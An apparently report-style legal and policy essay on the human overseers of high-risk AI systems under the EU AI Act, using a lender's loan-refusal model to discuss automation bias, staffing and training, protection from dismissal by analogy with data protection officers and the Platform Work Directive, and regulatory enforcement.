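The EDPS recommends teaching operators how the system works, where it fails, how to respond to common failures, and whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly includes training on cases with known wrong outputs in its definition of competence for oversight. For the lender's reviewers, this would mean practising on old refusals that turned out to be mistakes, including some that looked convincing.

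General AI training offers weaker protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

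Physicians given the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. But their accuracy still fell substantially, even though they were trained, had an average of 12.5 minutes per case (close to the lender's 15) and were allowed to disagree.

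The benefit of experience is clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

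Even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so the percentages will not apply to a real hospital or lender, but their order is still useful to a lender that plans to staff its review desk with new graduates. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced professionals relied less on the machine.

### What overseers need to know about the system's errors

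Warnings about particular outputs may work better than general cautions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation they saw came with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived these ratings and colours from three other language models.

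That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-specific warning together, so it cannot separate their effects. It is still the most useful of these experiments for deciding what to put on a reviewer's screen, because it changed the information and measured the effect.

Adding information does not always help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer interfaces changed how often participants followed AI advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. An auditor who saw only the override rate might have taken it as a sign of independent judgment, even though about two-thirds of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The EDPS describes a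 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. A neat explanation for a refusal could likewise make the freelancer's reviewer less inclined to open the file.

Error rates are particularly hard for a lender to provide, because it learns that it approved a bad loan when the borrower defaults but never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Its ordinary performance data can therefore make the model look better at refusing people than it is. The lender could ask experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the score, or it could approve a small share of borderline applicants and track their repayments. The second method is more reliable but costs more.

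### What "necessary support" should include

The AI Act does not define the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires for overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14 to determine what competence, training and support an overseer needs. They conclude that deployers, who control workload and the working environment, share the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias.

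By the same reasoning, if overseers are expected under Article 14 to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard it when appropriate, then any support is "necessary" if a reasonably capable person could not do these things without it. Article 26(3) leaves a lender free to organise its own resources, so it can choose between hiring a third reviewer and buying a better tool, but that freedom should not extend to setting a workload at which nobody could do the job.

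The table sets out what this reading would mean for the smaller lender.

| Support | Case reviewer | System overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | Staff hours for an average of 15 minutes per proposed refusal | Fixed hours each week, which other duties cannot take over |
| Deputies | Trained cover for holidays and illness | A named deputy with the same power to suspend the system |
| Logs and error rates | The applicant's documents, with known weaknesses of the model shown beside the score | Full logs, override and reversal figures, and error rates for different groups |
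| Paid training | Practice on known mistakes, during working hours | The same, plus training in how to test the model |
| Outside expertise | Through the system overseer | Money for an independent statistician or lawyer |

The time requirement should apply to the lender's staffing rather than to each file. A rule that kept every file open for 15 minutes would waste time on obvious cases and leave less for difficult ones. The lender could find the right average time per file by having reviewers work carefully through a sample with no queue waiting, and measure it again when the model or the lending policy changes.

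The lender also needs a plan for busy periods. If proposed refusals rise to 15,000 a year, reviewing them will take 3,750 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing less important work or adding reviewers. The lender could hold back refusal letters until someone has read the files, though waiting weeks for an answer also harms applicants.

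Reviewing a sample takes less staff time. With one reviewer, the lender could give half the refusals 15 minutes each and send out the rest unchecked. The EDPS accepts that sampling may be the only practical option at high volumes, but warns that reviewers usually see the decisions after they have taken effect and may miss errors that affect particular groups. Sampling suits a system overseer who is looking for patterns, but it doesn't help a freelancer whose refusal is sent out unchecked.

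The staffing calculation also has to include training. One reviewer's 32 hours of training a year take as much time as 128 reviews, and if the lender does not budget for those hours, the reviewer will have to train in the evening or hurry through the queue afterwards. Reviewers should also decide some applications without the system, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests, to keep the skills they need to disagree with it.

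Outside expertise matters most when the system overseer suspects a fault and cannot prove it. The provider's engineers know the model best, but they work for the company that sold it. An independent statistician could test whether the refusals of freelancers' loan applications are justified. If the head of consumer lending has to approve the invoice, the overseer is in the position the authority described for DPOs without their own budget, and may decide not to ask for help. The board should therefore set the money aside at the start of the year and let the overseer spend it.

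All this costs more than putting one person at the end of the process, but how much more depends on how heavily a deployer uses the system. A firm whose system proposes 200 refusals a year needs 50 hours of review, about an hour a week. It could share an outside expert with other firms, and an employee who has other duties could review the files if the firm cut those duties by an hour a week.

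## Protection from dismissal, penalty and blame

An early draft of the AI Act would have let overseers reject a system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The final Act has no such wording. It does not settle whether the lender's head of credit may give the employee a formal warning for approving the freelancer's loan against the model's recommendation.

### What became of the leaked draft

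The draft was dated January, and TechCrunch published it on 14 April 2021, a week before the European Commission presented its official proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) compare the two texts in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft required providers to specify organisational measures that would leave overseers free to disregard the system, and it required users (now called deployers in the Act) to carry out those measures. The company that sold the scoring model would have had to write this protection into its instructions, and a lender that punished a reviewer for overriding the model would have violated those instructions.

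The arrangement was awkward because it relied on a software company to decide how its customers should treat their own staff. A provider that wanted to sell to lenders had little reason to be strict. But the draft did at least recognise that a person with a working override button can be afraid to press it.

The official proposal instead stressed the user's discretion to organise its own resources. The user's main oversight duty was to follow the provider's instructions, so it was not liable for failing to oversee the system rigorously if those instructions did not require it. The words "competence, training and authority" appeared only in the preamble. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this a volte-face.

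The final Act restored part of what the proposal had dropped, but not the words about fear. Article 26(2) places a binding duty on the deployer to ensure that overseers have competence, training and authority, and adds "necessary support". Article 14(4)(d) now requires the system to make it possible for overseers to decide against using an output. Article 26(3) keeps the employer's discretion.

The leaked text was an internal draft that the Commission never formally proposed, so a lender would have a weak argument that the legislators considered this protection and rejected it. The employee could make a better argument, that someone who expects to be punished for using a power does not have the "necessary authority". A court might well accept this if the lender disciplined everyone who overrode the model. Even then, the lender would have breached a duty under a law on AI systems, and national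 employment law would still decide whether the employee gets the job back.

### Leistritz and the limits of the GDPR's ban

The GDPR is more explicit, since Article 38(3) forbids an organisation from dismissing or penalising its DPO for performing DPO tasks. The leading judgment on this rule is *Leistritz* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The German company Leistritz employed a woman known in the judgment as LH as its head of legal affairs from 15 January 2018 and made her its data protection officer on 1 February. On 13 July it gave her notice, effective from 15 August, because it was reorganising and planned to outsource its legal advice and data protection work. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone was unhappy with her advice.

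LH would probably have lost if she had only the GDPR's ban to rely on. German law gave her much more protection. An employer that has to appoint a DPO can end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the employer to wait for a notice period to end. The employer must act within two weeks of learning those facts. The protection continues for a year after the person stops being DPO, so the employer cannot simply take away the role and then dismiss them. The lower courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause and that LH's dismissal was invalid.

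Leistritz appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which asked whether the GDPR allows a country to protect a DPO this strongly. Most German legal writers thought it did. A minority objected that such protection puts economic pressure on a company to keep a DPO long term once it has appointed one.

The Court of Justice began with the ordinary meaning of the GDPR's ban. The ban covers any decision that ends a DPO's duties, puts the DPO at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, and it protects outside contractors as well as employees. But it applies only to decisions related to the DPO's tasks. Its purpose is to preserve the DPO's functional independence, and it does not regulate the whole employment relationship.

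The Court also said that general protection against dismissal belongs to social policy, where the EU can set minimum standards through directives and Member States may be stricter. Germany could therefore require just cause even for a dismissal unrelated to data protection. But the Court added that national law must not prevent an employer from dismissing a DPO who no longer has the professional qualities for the job or does not carry out the tasks as the GDPR requires.

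Under the judgment, the GDPR, a law about data, could include a ban on punishing people for doing one particular task, so the AI Act could plausibly include one to protect AI overseers. A rule allowing employers to dismiss overseers only for just cause would be general employment law, and would more naturally come from Member States or a separate directive.

Fajgielski (2023), in *The Termination of the Employment Contract of a Data Protection Officer*, approves of the judgment but has doubts about protection as strong as Germany's. He reads "performing tasks" as performing them properly, so an employer can remove a DPO who fails to monitor compliance, lacks the necessary knowledge or has a conflict of interests, as well as one who harasses colleagues or steals. He would also let a company outsource the role to save money, because forbidding this would restrict its economic freedom too much.

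Fajgielski acknowledges that an employer may invent a lawful reason. He relies on the data protection authority to examine the reason and impose a fine if it is false. So in practice, the employer should be able to show that the DPO's proper work was not the real cause. Most Member States have no special rule like Germany's, so their DPOs are protected only by the general ban.

Limiting protection to "proper" performance would cause more trouble for a case reviewer than for a DPO. If the employee approves the freelancer's loan in March and the freelancer defaults in October, the lender can say that the override was a mistake and therefore not proper performance. Reviewers would be protected only when they turned out to be right, which they cannot know in advance. Protection for overseers should depend on whether the reviewer had reasonable grounds at the time, such as two years of steady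 bank statements, and not on whether the loan was repaid.

### How often employers punish DPOs

In the survey published by the EDPB, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents in each country reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. This is the survey's most encouraging figure on independence, but it is also among the least reliable.

Most respondents were organisations, which had good reason not to report illegally punishing a DPO. The EDPB adds that conflicts of interest may have lowered the figure. A DPO who also helps to run the business has less reason to criticise it and so gives it less reason to retaliate. Dismissed DPOs were also unlikely to fill in the questionnaire, and their successors may not have known why the post was vacant.

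A low rate of punishment can be a sign of fear. If every DPO avoided giving unwelcome advice, no employer would need to punish one. An employer who can use milder methods, such as telling a DPO what to write or cutting the DPO's budget, also seldom needs to dismiss one.

This evidence does not prove that punishment is common, but even a low rate could affect many people. More than 700,000 organisations have registered a DPO, so a rate of 1% would mean about 7,000 DPOs punished. Colleagues who hear about a case may also take it as a warning.

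One authority found no dismissals or penalties among the organisations it contacted, but no safeguards to prevent them either. The EDPB considers the lack of safeguards a problem, although it is not in itself a breach of the GDPR. It recommends an "engagement letter" that sets out the DPO's duties and working conditions, and says that DPOs should be able to collect evidence of interference. Being able to collect evidence would be particularly useful to AI overseers, because a dismissed reviewer usually loses access to the lender's computers the same day, and with it the record of overrides that might explain the dismissal.

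### Removal with someone else's consent

Some laws require a third party's agreement before an organisation can remove the person who checks it. EU institutions appoint their DPOs for three to five years under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, their counterpart to the GDPR. An institution can dismiss its DPO from the post only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the role and the European Data Protection Supervisor consents.

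This is stronger than an ordinary ban because a DPO in an EU institution remains in the post while the Supervisor considers the reasons for dismissal. A DPO at a private company who suspects retaliation has to challenge the dismissal afterwards, perhaps for years and without a salary.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, offers weaker protection. Article 41 requires the largest platforms and search engines to have an independent compliance function, and they cannot remove its head without prior approval from their management body. This protects the head of compliance from executives below the management body, but not from a management body that no longer wants to hear warnings.

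Approval by the board would suit the lender's system overseer. It takes almost no extra work and removes the decision from the head of consumer lending, whose loans the overseer may have stopped. Consent from the market surveillance authority would protect the overseer better but be much harder to run. The authority would have to judge staffing decisions at thousands of companies, whereas the Supervisor deals only with EU institutions. Neither method is practical for forty case reviewers.

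### A directive that protects people who override

EU law protects one group of people who override automated decisions. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. Their software may assign jobs, set pay and assess performance.

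Article 10(2) requires these platforms to have enough people to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". They must also have protection from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

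Suppose a delivery company's software cuts a courier's pay after a run of late deliveries. The overseer finds that a bridge on the route was closed and reverses the cut. The company may not dismiss the overseer for this. The ban on dismissal or "its equivalent" should also cover ending a freelance overseer's contract. Nor may the company issue a written warning or impose "other adverse treatment", which is broad enough to include a smaller bonus or a transfer to the night shift.

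The protection applies only where overseers exercise their functions, so a platform can still dismiss an overseer for theft. The article has no rule for overseers who do the job badly, so national courts may have to decide whether a careless override counts as exercising the function.

Article 10 also requires the platform to act on some of the overseer's findings. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. If oversight or evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

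*The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, cites a European Commission expert report that describes this as oversight "on the loop", with active monitoring and intervention where necessary. The people protected will therefore often resemble system overseers, though the express reference to overriding decisions also covers some of the work of case reviewers.

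The protection may not cover others who do similar work. Article 11 requires each platform to designate contact persons who can discuss an automated decision with the worker it affects. They too need competence, training and authority, but the article does not protect them from dismissal. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but does not mention that person's job security. A platform could give these tasks to staff who have no formal oversight function and then argue that Article 10(2) does not cover them.

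The EU adopted the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive in the same year, and both use the words "competence, training and authority". Only the directive specifies that this authority includes overriding decisions, and only the directive protects the people who have it. Some platforms will have to comply with both laws, because the AI Act treats many systems for managing workers as high-risk. From December 2027, an overseer at a delivery company could have protection under the directive that an overseer at a lender lacks, although both correct automated decisions.

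### Who has to prove the reason

Employers who dismiss an overseer for too many overrides usually give another reason in the dismissal letter, such as a reorganisation or poor teamwork. The overseer's protection therefore depends heavily on who has to prove the real reason.

Article 23 of the directive lets people who work through platforms demand written reasons if they think a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive. If they then establish facts from which a court may presume that this happened, the platform has to prove that it had a different reason. Member States need not shift the burden of proof where the court itself investigates the facts.

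Article 23 covers only "persons performing platform work", and an overseer in the company's office is usually not one of them. Article 22, which protects against adverse treatment after a complaint, has the same limit. The overseer therefore has a right under Article 10(2) but lacks the procedural help that would make it easier to enforce. Article 23 might cover overseers whom a platform recruits as gig workers through its own app, but they would still have to show that overriding a decision counts as exercising a right under the directive.

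Two other provisions may still help an ordinary overseer. Under Article 21, national courts hearing a case about the directive must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, which could include override logs and managers' emails. Article 19 lets workers' representatives, and organisations with a legitimate interest in defending platform workers' rights, bring proceedings to enforce any obligation in the directive. A couriers' union could argue that these obligations include the duty not to punish overseers, since couriers are harmed if overseers are afraid to correct mistakes.

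Countries could easily fill the gap when they write the directive into national law. They could let an overseer demand written reasons for a dismissal and, where the timing or circumstances look suspicious, require the platform to prove its case. If the lender's employee had the same right, six years of good appraisals, a month in which overrides doubled, and a dismissal two weeks later might be enough to make the lender prove its case. The lender would then have to produce, for example, a reorganisation plan that it had approved before the overrides began.

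### Fines for punishing an overseer

Under Article 24 of the directive, data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as data protection is concerned. Wray explains that other matters in those articles fall to labour inspectorates or similar bodies. The dismissal of an overseer could fall to either type of authority, because it is an employment dispute that also weakens a safeguard for personal data. The directive requires the authorities to cooperate, but an overseer could still wait months while they decide who is responsible.

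Infringements of Articles 7 to 11 carry the GDPR's higher maximum fine, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The maximum for breaching the GDPR's own rules on DPOs is half that, €10 million or 2%. So a platform that dismisses an overseer could face a larger fine than a company that unlawfully dismisses its DPO. For infringements outside data protection law, each country sets its own penalties, which must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

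Automated management can lead to large fines. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The case involved drivers rather than overseers. Fines go to the state, so an overseer who wants compensation or reinstatement normally has to bring a claim under national employment law.

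### Most countries missed the deadline

Member States had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that all but four had missed the deadline. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had completed consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

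Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)).

Delay matters to overseers because an employee generally cannot directly enforce a directive against a private employer. A German court should interpret existing German law in line with the directive where it can. But an overseer at a private delivery company in Berlin cannot simply cite Article 10(2), whereas an overseer in Tallinn may be able to cite the Estonian law.

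Overseers could also be poorly protected even if the deadline is met. Public debate has mostly been about whether couriers and drivers are employees, and a single sentence about office staff could easily be weakened in a national law. But platforms have paid attention to the oversight rules. According to *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, from the Estonian trade union confederation EAKL, the delivery company Wolt objected to an Estonian draft that required "continuous" human oversight and asked for "regular" oversight instead.

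The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that implement directives late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on another directive, which protects whistleblowers.

### What whistleblower law covers

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to people who report infringements of the Act. This is the clearest protection from retaliation that the Act offers an overseer, although it covers anyone who learns of an infringement through their work.

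The directive forbids many kinds of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, withheld promotion and a negative performance assessment. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but they keep their protection even if it turns out to be wrong. They can use the employer's internal reporting channel or go straight to a competent authority. The directive protects going to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

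Whistleblowers also benefit from a shifted burden of proof, which platform overseers lack. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes it was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds.

Suppose a team leader tells the lender's reviewers to confirm every refusal without opening the file. Once Article 26(2) applies, this would probably be an infringement, and an employee who reported it would have good protection. Until then, the employee could rely on the whistleblower directive's coverage of data protection law, because confirming refusals without reading the files may breach the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

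However, whistleblower law probably does not help if the head of credit takes away an employee's bonus for approving the freelancer's loan. The override corrects a poor lending decision, which a lender can make without breaking any law, so the employee has not reported an infringement. Requiring a formal report with every override would solve that legal problem, but it would give reviewers even more paperwork than the Polish counsellors had.

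A system overseer is more likely to qualify. If the overseer warns that the new model may be discriminating against women and the lender refuses to suspend it, the lender may be in breach of Article 26(5), and the overseer can report this. But a warning in the overseer's regular report to the board may not count as a report through a channel that the whistleblower directive recognises, so a careful overseer would also send it through the official channel.

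Whistleblower law therefore works best after the relationship between an overseer and an employer has broken down. An overseer also needs protection for the small disagreements that are part of the job. Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive comes closer to providing this because it protects the exercise of the oversight function.

### When the overseer gets the blame

An overseer can also suffer for failing to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

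One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone overlooks how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

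The lender's employee could be in a similar, less dramatic position. A newspaper might discover that the model has refused hundreds of sound applications from freelancers, and the lender might reply that a trained member of staff reviewed every one. That would be true, and the employee's name would be on the files, but the reply would leave out that the employee had seven minutes for each file and no figures showing that refusals of freelancers had risen.

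Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected similar blame-shifting between companies when they discussed the proposed ban on social scoring. Vendors would blame the organisations that used their systems, while those organisations would claim that the score had never fully determined the outcome. An individual reviewer is even easier to blame, because the system's records often show who confirmed a decision. For biometric identification, the AI Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified a match.

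The AI Act places its duties on organisations, so its fines would fall on the lender rather than the employee. National law determines whether an overseer could face a criminal charge or a claim from the employer for its losses. Several countries, including Germany, limit what an employer can recover from an employee for ordinary carelessness. Most reviewers are more likely to face a warning or a bad appraisal.

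Fear of blame encourages reviewers to agree with the model. Suppose the lender's employee reviews 100 refused freelancers and correctly estimates that 90 would repay. If the employee approves all 100, ten will default, and the lender will record ten losses beside the employee's name. If the employee confirms all 100 refusals, the lender will wrongly refuse 90 applicants and hardly ever discover the mistakes.

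A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame compares the chances that someone will discover a mistake. The chance is 10% for each override and, if one refused applicant in a hundred complains successfully, 1% for each confirmed refusal. The reviewer is therefore safest confirming every refusal, although nine applicants in ten deserve a loan. Protection from dismissal for overriding will achieve little if the lender can still mark the reviewer down for each default.

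If a reviewer overrides the model's refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender could treat the default as its own business risk, as it does with loans that the model approved. It should judge reviewers on whether their decisions were reasonable given the information they had. If nine in ten such loans are repaid, a default is no evidence that the reviewer was careless.

A reviewer should still answer for serious misconduct, such as approving loans for bribes or confirming hundreds of files without opening them despite having ample time. The four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues offer a fair test. Before disciplining an overseer for missing an error, the lender should have to show that the person had the power to correct it, the information to recognise it, and enough time and rest to pay attention. If any of these was missing, the lender should first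 correct the working conditions it controls.

### Would protection entrench poor performers?

Employers can reasonably object that these protections could make bad reviewers hard to remove. Such reviewers can do harm by approving loans that people cannot afford or refusing applicants out of prejudice. If every attempt to remove one leads to a claim of retaliation, managers may give up. An employee who expects to be dismissed might even start overriding the AI system's refusals so that the dismissal looks like retaliation.

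The answer depends on how strong the protection is. The table shows what each kind of rule would allow if it covered the lender's case reviewers.

| What the lender does | A ban like the GDPR's | Just cause, as in Germany | Whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a reviewer for reasonable overrides | Unlawful | Unlawful | No protection unless the reviewer reported an infringement |
| Denies a promotion because of those overrides | Unlawful | Not covered by the rule on dismissal, so a separate ban is needed | No protection unless the reviewer reported an infringement |
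| Outsources the review desk to save money | Probably lawful if that is the real reason | Unlawful, on the view of the lower courts in *Leistritz* | Lawful, but the lender must prove its reason to a reviewer who reported an infringement |
| Dismisses a reviewer who cannot interpret a bank statement | Lawful | The law must leave some way to do this | Lawful, with the same burden of proof |

The objection has little force against a ban like the GDPR's, which leaves the employer free to act on incompetence, but more against the German rule. Leistritz could not dismiss LH even though it no longer wanted an in-house legal department and she had been its DPO for less than six months. The Court of Justice of the European Union insisted that an employer must be able to remove an unqualified DPO, but did not say how poor the DPO's work has to be to justify removal.

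Just-cause protection for forty reviewers would be a serious burden on the lender. If applications fell by half, the lender would need only twenty reviewers but could not dismiss the other twenty for that reason. It would probably respond by appointing as few overseers as possible or hiring them on short contracts, which would leave applicants worse off. The economic pressure that worried some German lawyers is much greater for a whole department than for one DPO.

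Case reviewers therefore need a ban on adverse treatment for reasonable oversight decisions, with the burden of proof shifted to the employer. The lender could still remove a poor reviewer if it had evidence from a fair check. For example, reviewers with no stake in the number of refusals could re-examine 40 overrides and 40 confirmed refusals by each colleague. If they agreed with 34 of one person's overrides and only six of another's, the second person would need retraining or a different job. The lender could also use this evidence to defeat a false claim of retaliation, provided that it checked everyone in the same way and started checking before the dispute.

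The case for just-cause protection is stronger for the system overseer. The lender has only one, so the burden is limited, and a single decision by that person can stop thousands of loans and anger the company's most senior people. A fixed term of perhaps four years would reduce the risk of keeping a weak overseer indefinitely. The lender would also have to be barred from refusing renewal because the overseer had suspended the model. Otherwise, an overseer who hopes for a second term may become more reluctant to suspend it as the first term ends.

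The German rule that protection lasts for a year after the role ends would also be useful here. System overseers will often return to ordinary jobs at the lender, where they may report to a manager whose product they once stopped.

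## How regulators and courts can check and enforce authority

The lender's written policy might let reviewers override refusals and forbid managers to punish them for it, but the head of credit might still restore most of the refusals the next morning. The policy will change nothing unless someone learns of this, an authority can investigate and prove it, and the lender stands to lose more from the practice than it gains. Data protection authorities have had the same problems detecting, proving and deterring violations of the rules on data protection officers since 2018.

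### What data protection authorities did about DPOs

Breaches of the GDPR's rules on DPOs carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the EDPB, ten of the authorities in its 2023 survey had already taken action to enforce these rules. Belgium's authority examined DPOs' working conditions most closely. Its eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023 covered independence, support, involvement, reporting to top management, failure to appoint a DPO and conflicts of interest. One of them imposed the €50,000 fine over a DPO who also headed other departments. The Czech authority audited ministries and found that the Foreign Ministry had neither involved its DPO properly nor given them enough resources.

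Much of the other enforcement concerned whether an organisation had a DPO at all. France's authority ordered 22 municipalities to appoint one in May 2022. Portugal's authority fined local governments and other public bodies that had none. In 2022 Slovenia's authority found that about 520 public bodies had not told it who their DPO was, and it took no further action after they sent in the details. Such breaches are easy to prove because an authority only has to check its own register, whereas proving that a manager pressures a DPO takes documents and witnesses.

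By January 2024 the Dutch authority had taken no decision solely about a DPO. When it fined an organisation for another breach, as it did with the Dutch tax authorities, it mostly treated the DPO's position as a secondary finding or a reason to increase the fine. Authorities in some countries could not fine public bodies, so they could only issue reprimands and orders in the sector where DPOs most often lack resources.

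### Decisions since 2024

The Polish authority, UODO, has decided a case about Toyota Bank Polska, a company much like the lender. The bank scored its customers' creditworthiness, and its DPO also worked as an IT auditor and security specialist. The DPO reported to the director of the security department, who managed data processing operations, instead of to the bank's management board. The EDPB's *Polish SA* gives the fine for this as €60,000. The bank paid a larger fine of €72,000 for leaving the credit-score profiling out of its records and its impact assessment.

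The bank appealed and lost in September 2025. UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the appeal brought by Toyota Bank Polska* (2025) reports the court's view that the bank had not taken adequate steps to ensure that the DPO received no instructions. The reporting line was therefore enough evidence, and the authority did not need to produce an order from the director. A similar approach would help AI overseers, since managers rarely give written orders to leave a refusal in place.

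Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner on 10 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*. The fine covered weak internal controls as well as the position of the data protection officer (DPO). Eva Jarbekk, a partner at the law firm Schjødt, describes the evidence. The DPO spent half the job as an associate lawyer, and only a blank line in the job description's spreadsheet separated the two sets of tasks. According to the job description, the DPO reported to senior management, but there was no routine for doing so. Internal emails mentioned a large backlog of impact assessments. An outside DPO who had held the post for a time had complained in writing of "interference in reporting". Datatilsynet also considered a half-time post insufficient for a company of about 1,500 employees, and objected that the DPO's line manager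 approved data protection spending case by case.

Most of this evidence came from the company's own files, and the investigation began with anonymous tips, according to GRC Report's *Telenor ASA Faces Sanctions for Deficiencies in Data Protection Officer Scheme*. The authority reduced the fine because it had taken so long to handle the case and had found no specific harm to anyone's privacy. An authority that checks an AI overseer's position before a scandal would usually have no proven harm to cite either.

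The table adds three fines for having no DPO or not reporting one. They come from another EDPB notice, also titled *Polish SA*, and from *Municipality of Palma di Montechiaro* and *Comune di Avola*, two entries in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker database of fines.

| Date | Organisation | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Polish public body | No DPO | €5,814 |
| December 2024 | Toyota Bank Polska | DPO reported to a department head | €60,000 |
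| March 2025 | Palma di Montechiaro, Italy | No DPO | €3,000 |
| March 2025 | Telenor, Norway | No proper reporting line or check of the DPO's independence, and weak internal controls | About €350,000 (under appeal in March 2026) |
| October 2025 | Avola, Italy | Did not send the authority its DPO's contact details | €2,000 |

Austria's authority also fined a company for making its managing director the DPO, according to Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO*. Such cases are unusual. The law firm CMS, which tracks GDPR fines, counts very few for failing to appoint a DPO or involve one sufficiently. All the fines in the table are far below the €10 million ceiling.

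### Appointments more than changed behaviour

Enforcement has clearly led organisations to name DPOs, but there is much less evidence that it has made DPOs more independent. The EDPB lists authorities' decisions but seldom reports what happened to the DPO afterwards. Belgium's authority had taken its eight decisions by the summer of 2023, yet most public-sector respondents to its survey that year still called the DPO's resources insufficient. Conditions might have been worse without the decisions, so this is only weak evidence that they were ineffective.

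Telenor's reaction is more worrying because it shows that enforcement can remove a voluntary safeguard it was supposed to improve. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) reports that the company discontinued its DPO arrangement after the authority notified it of the case. Telenor had argued that the parent company never needed a DPO and had appointed one voluntarily. Jarbekk concludes that a company with no duty to appoint a DPO can avoid the rules by using a different job title.

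The lender could not escape so easily, because Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require every deployer of a high-risk system to assign overseers. But it could formally assign two people and call the other thirty-eight "case handlers". An authority would then have to examine the work those thirty-eight people actually do.

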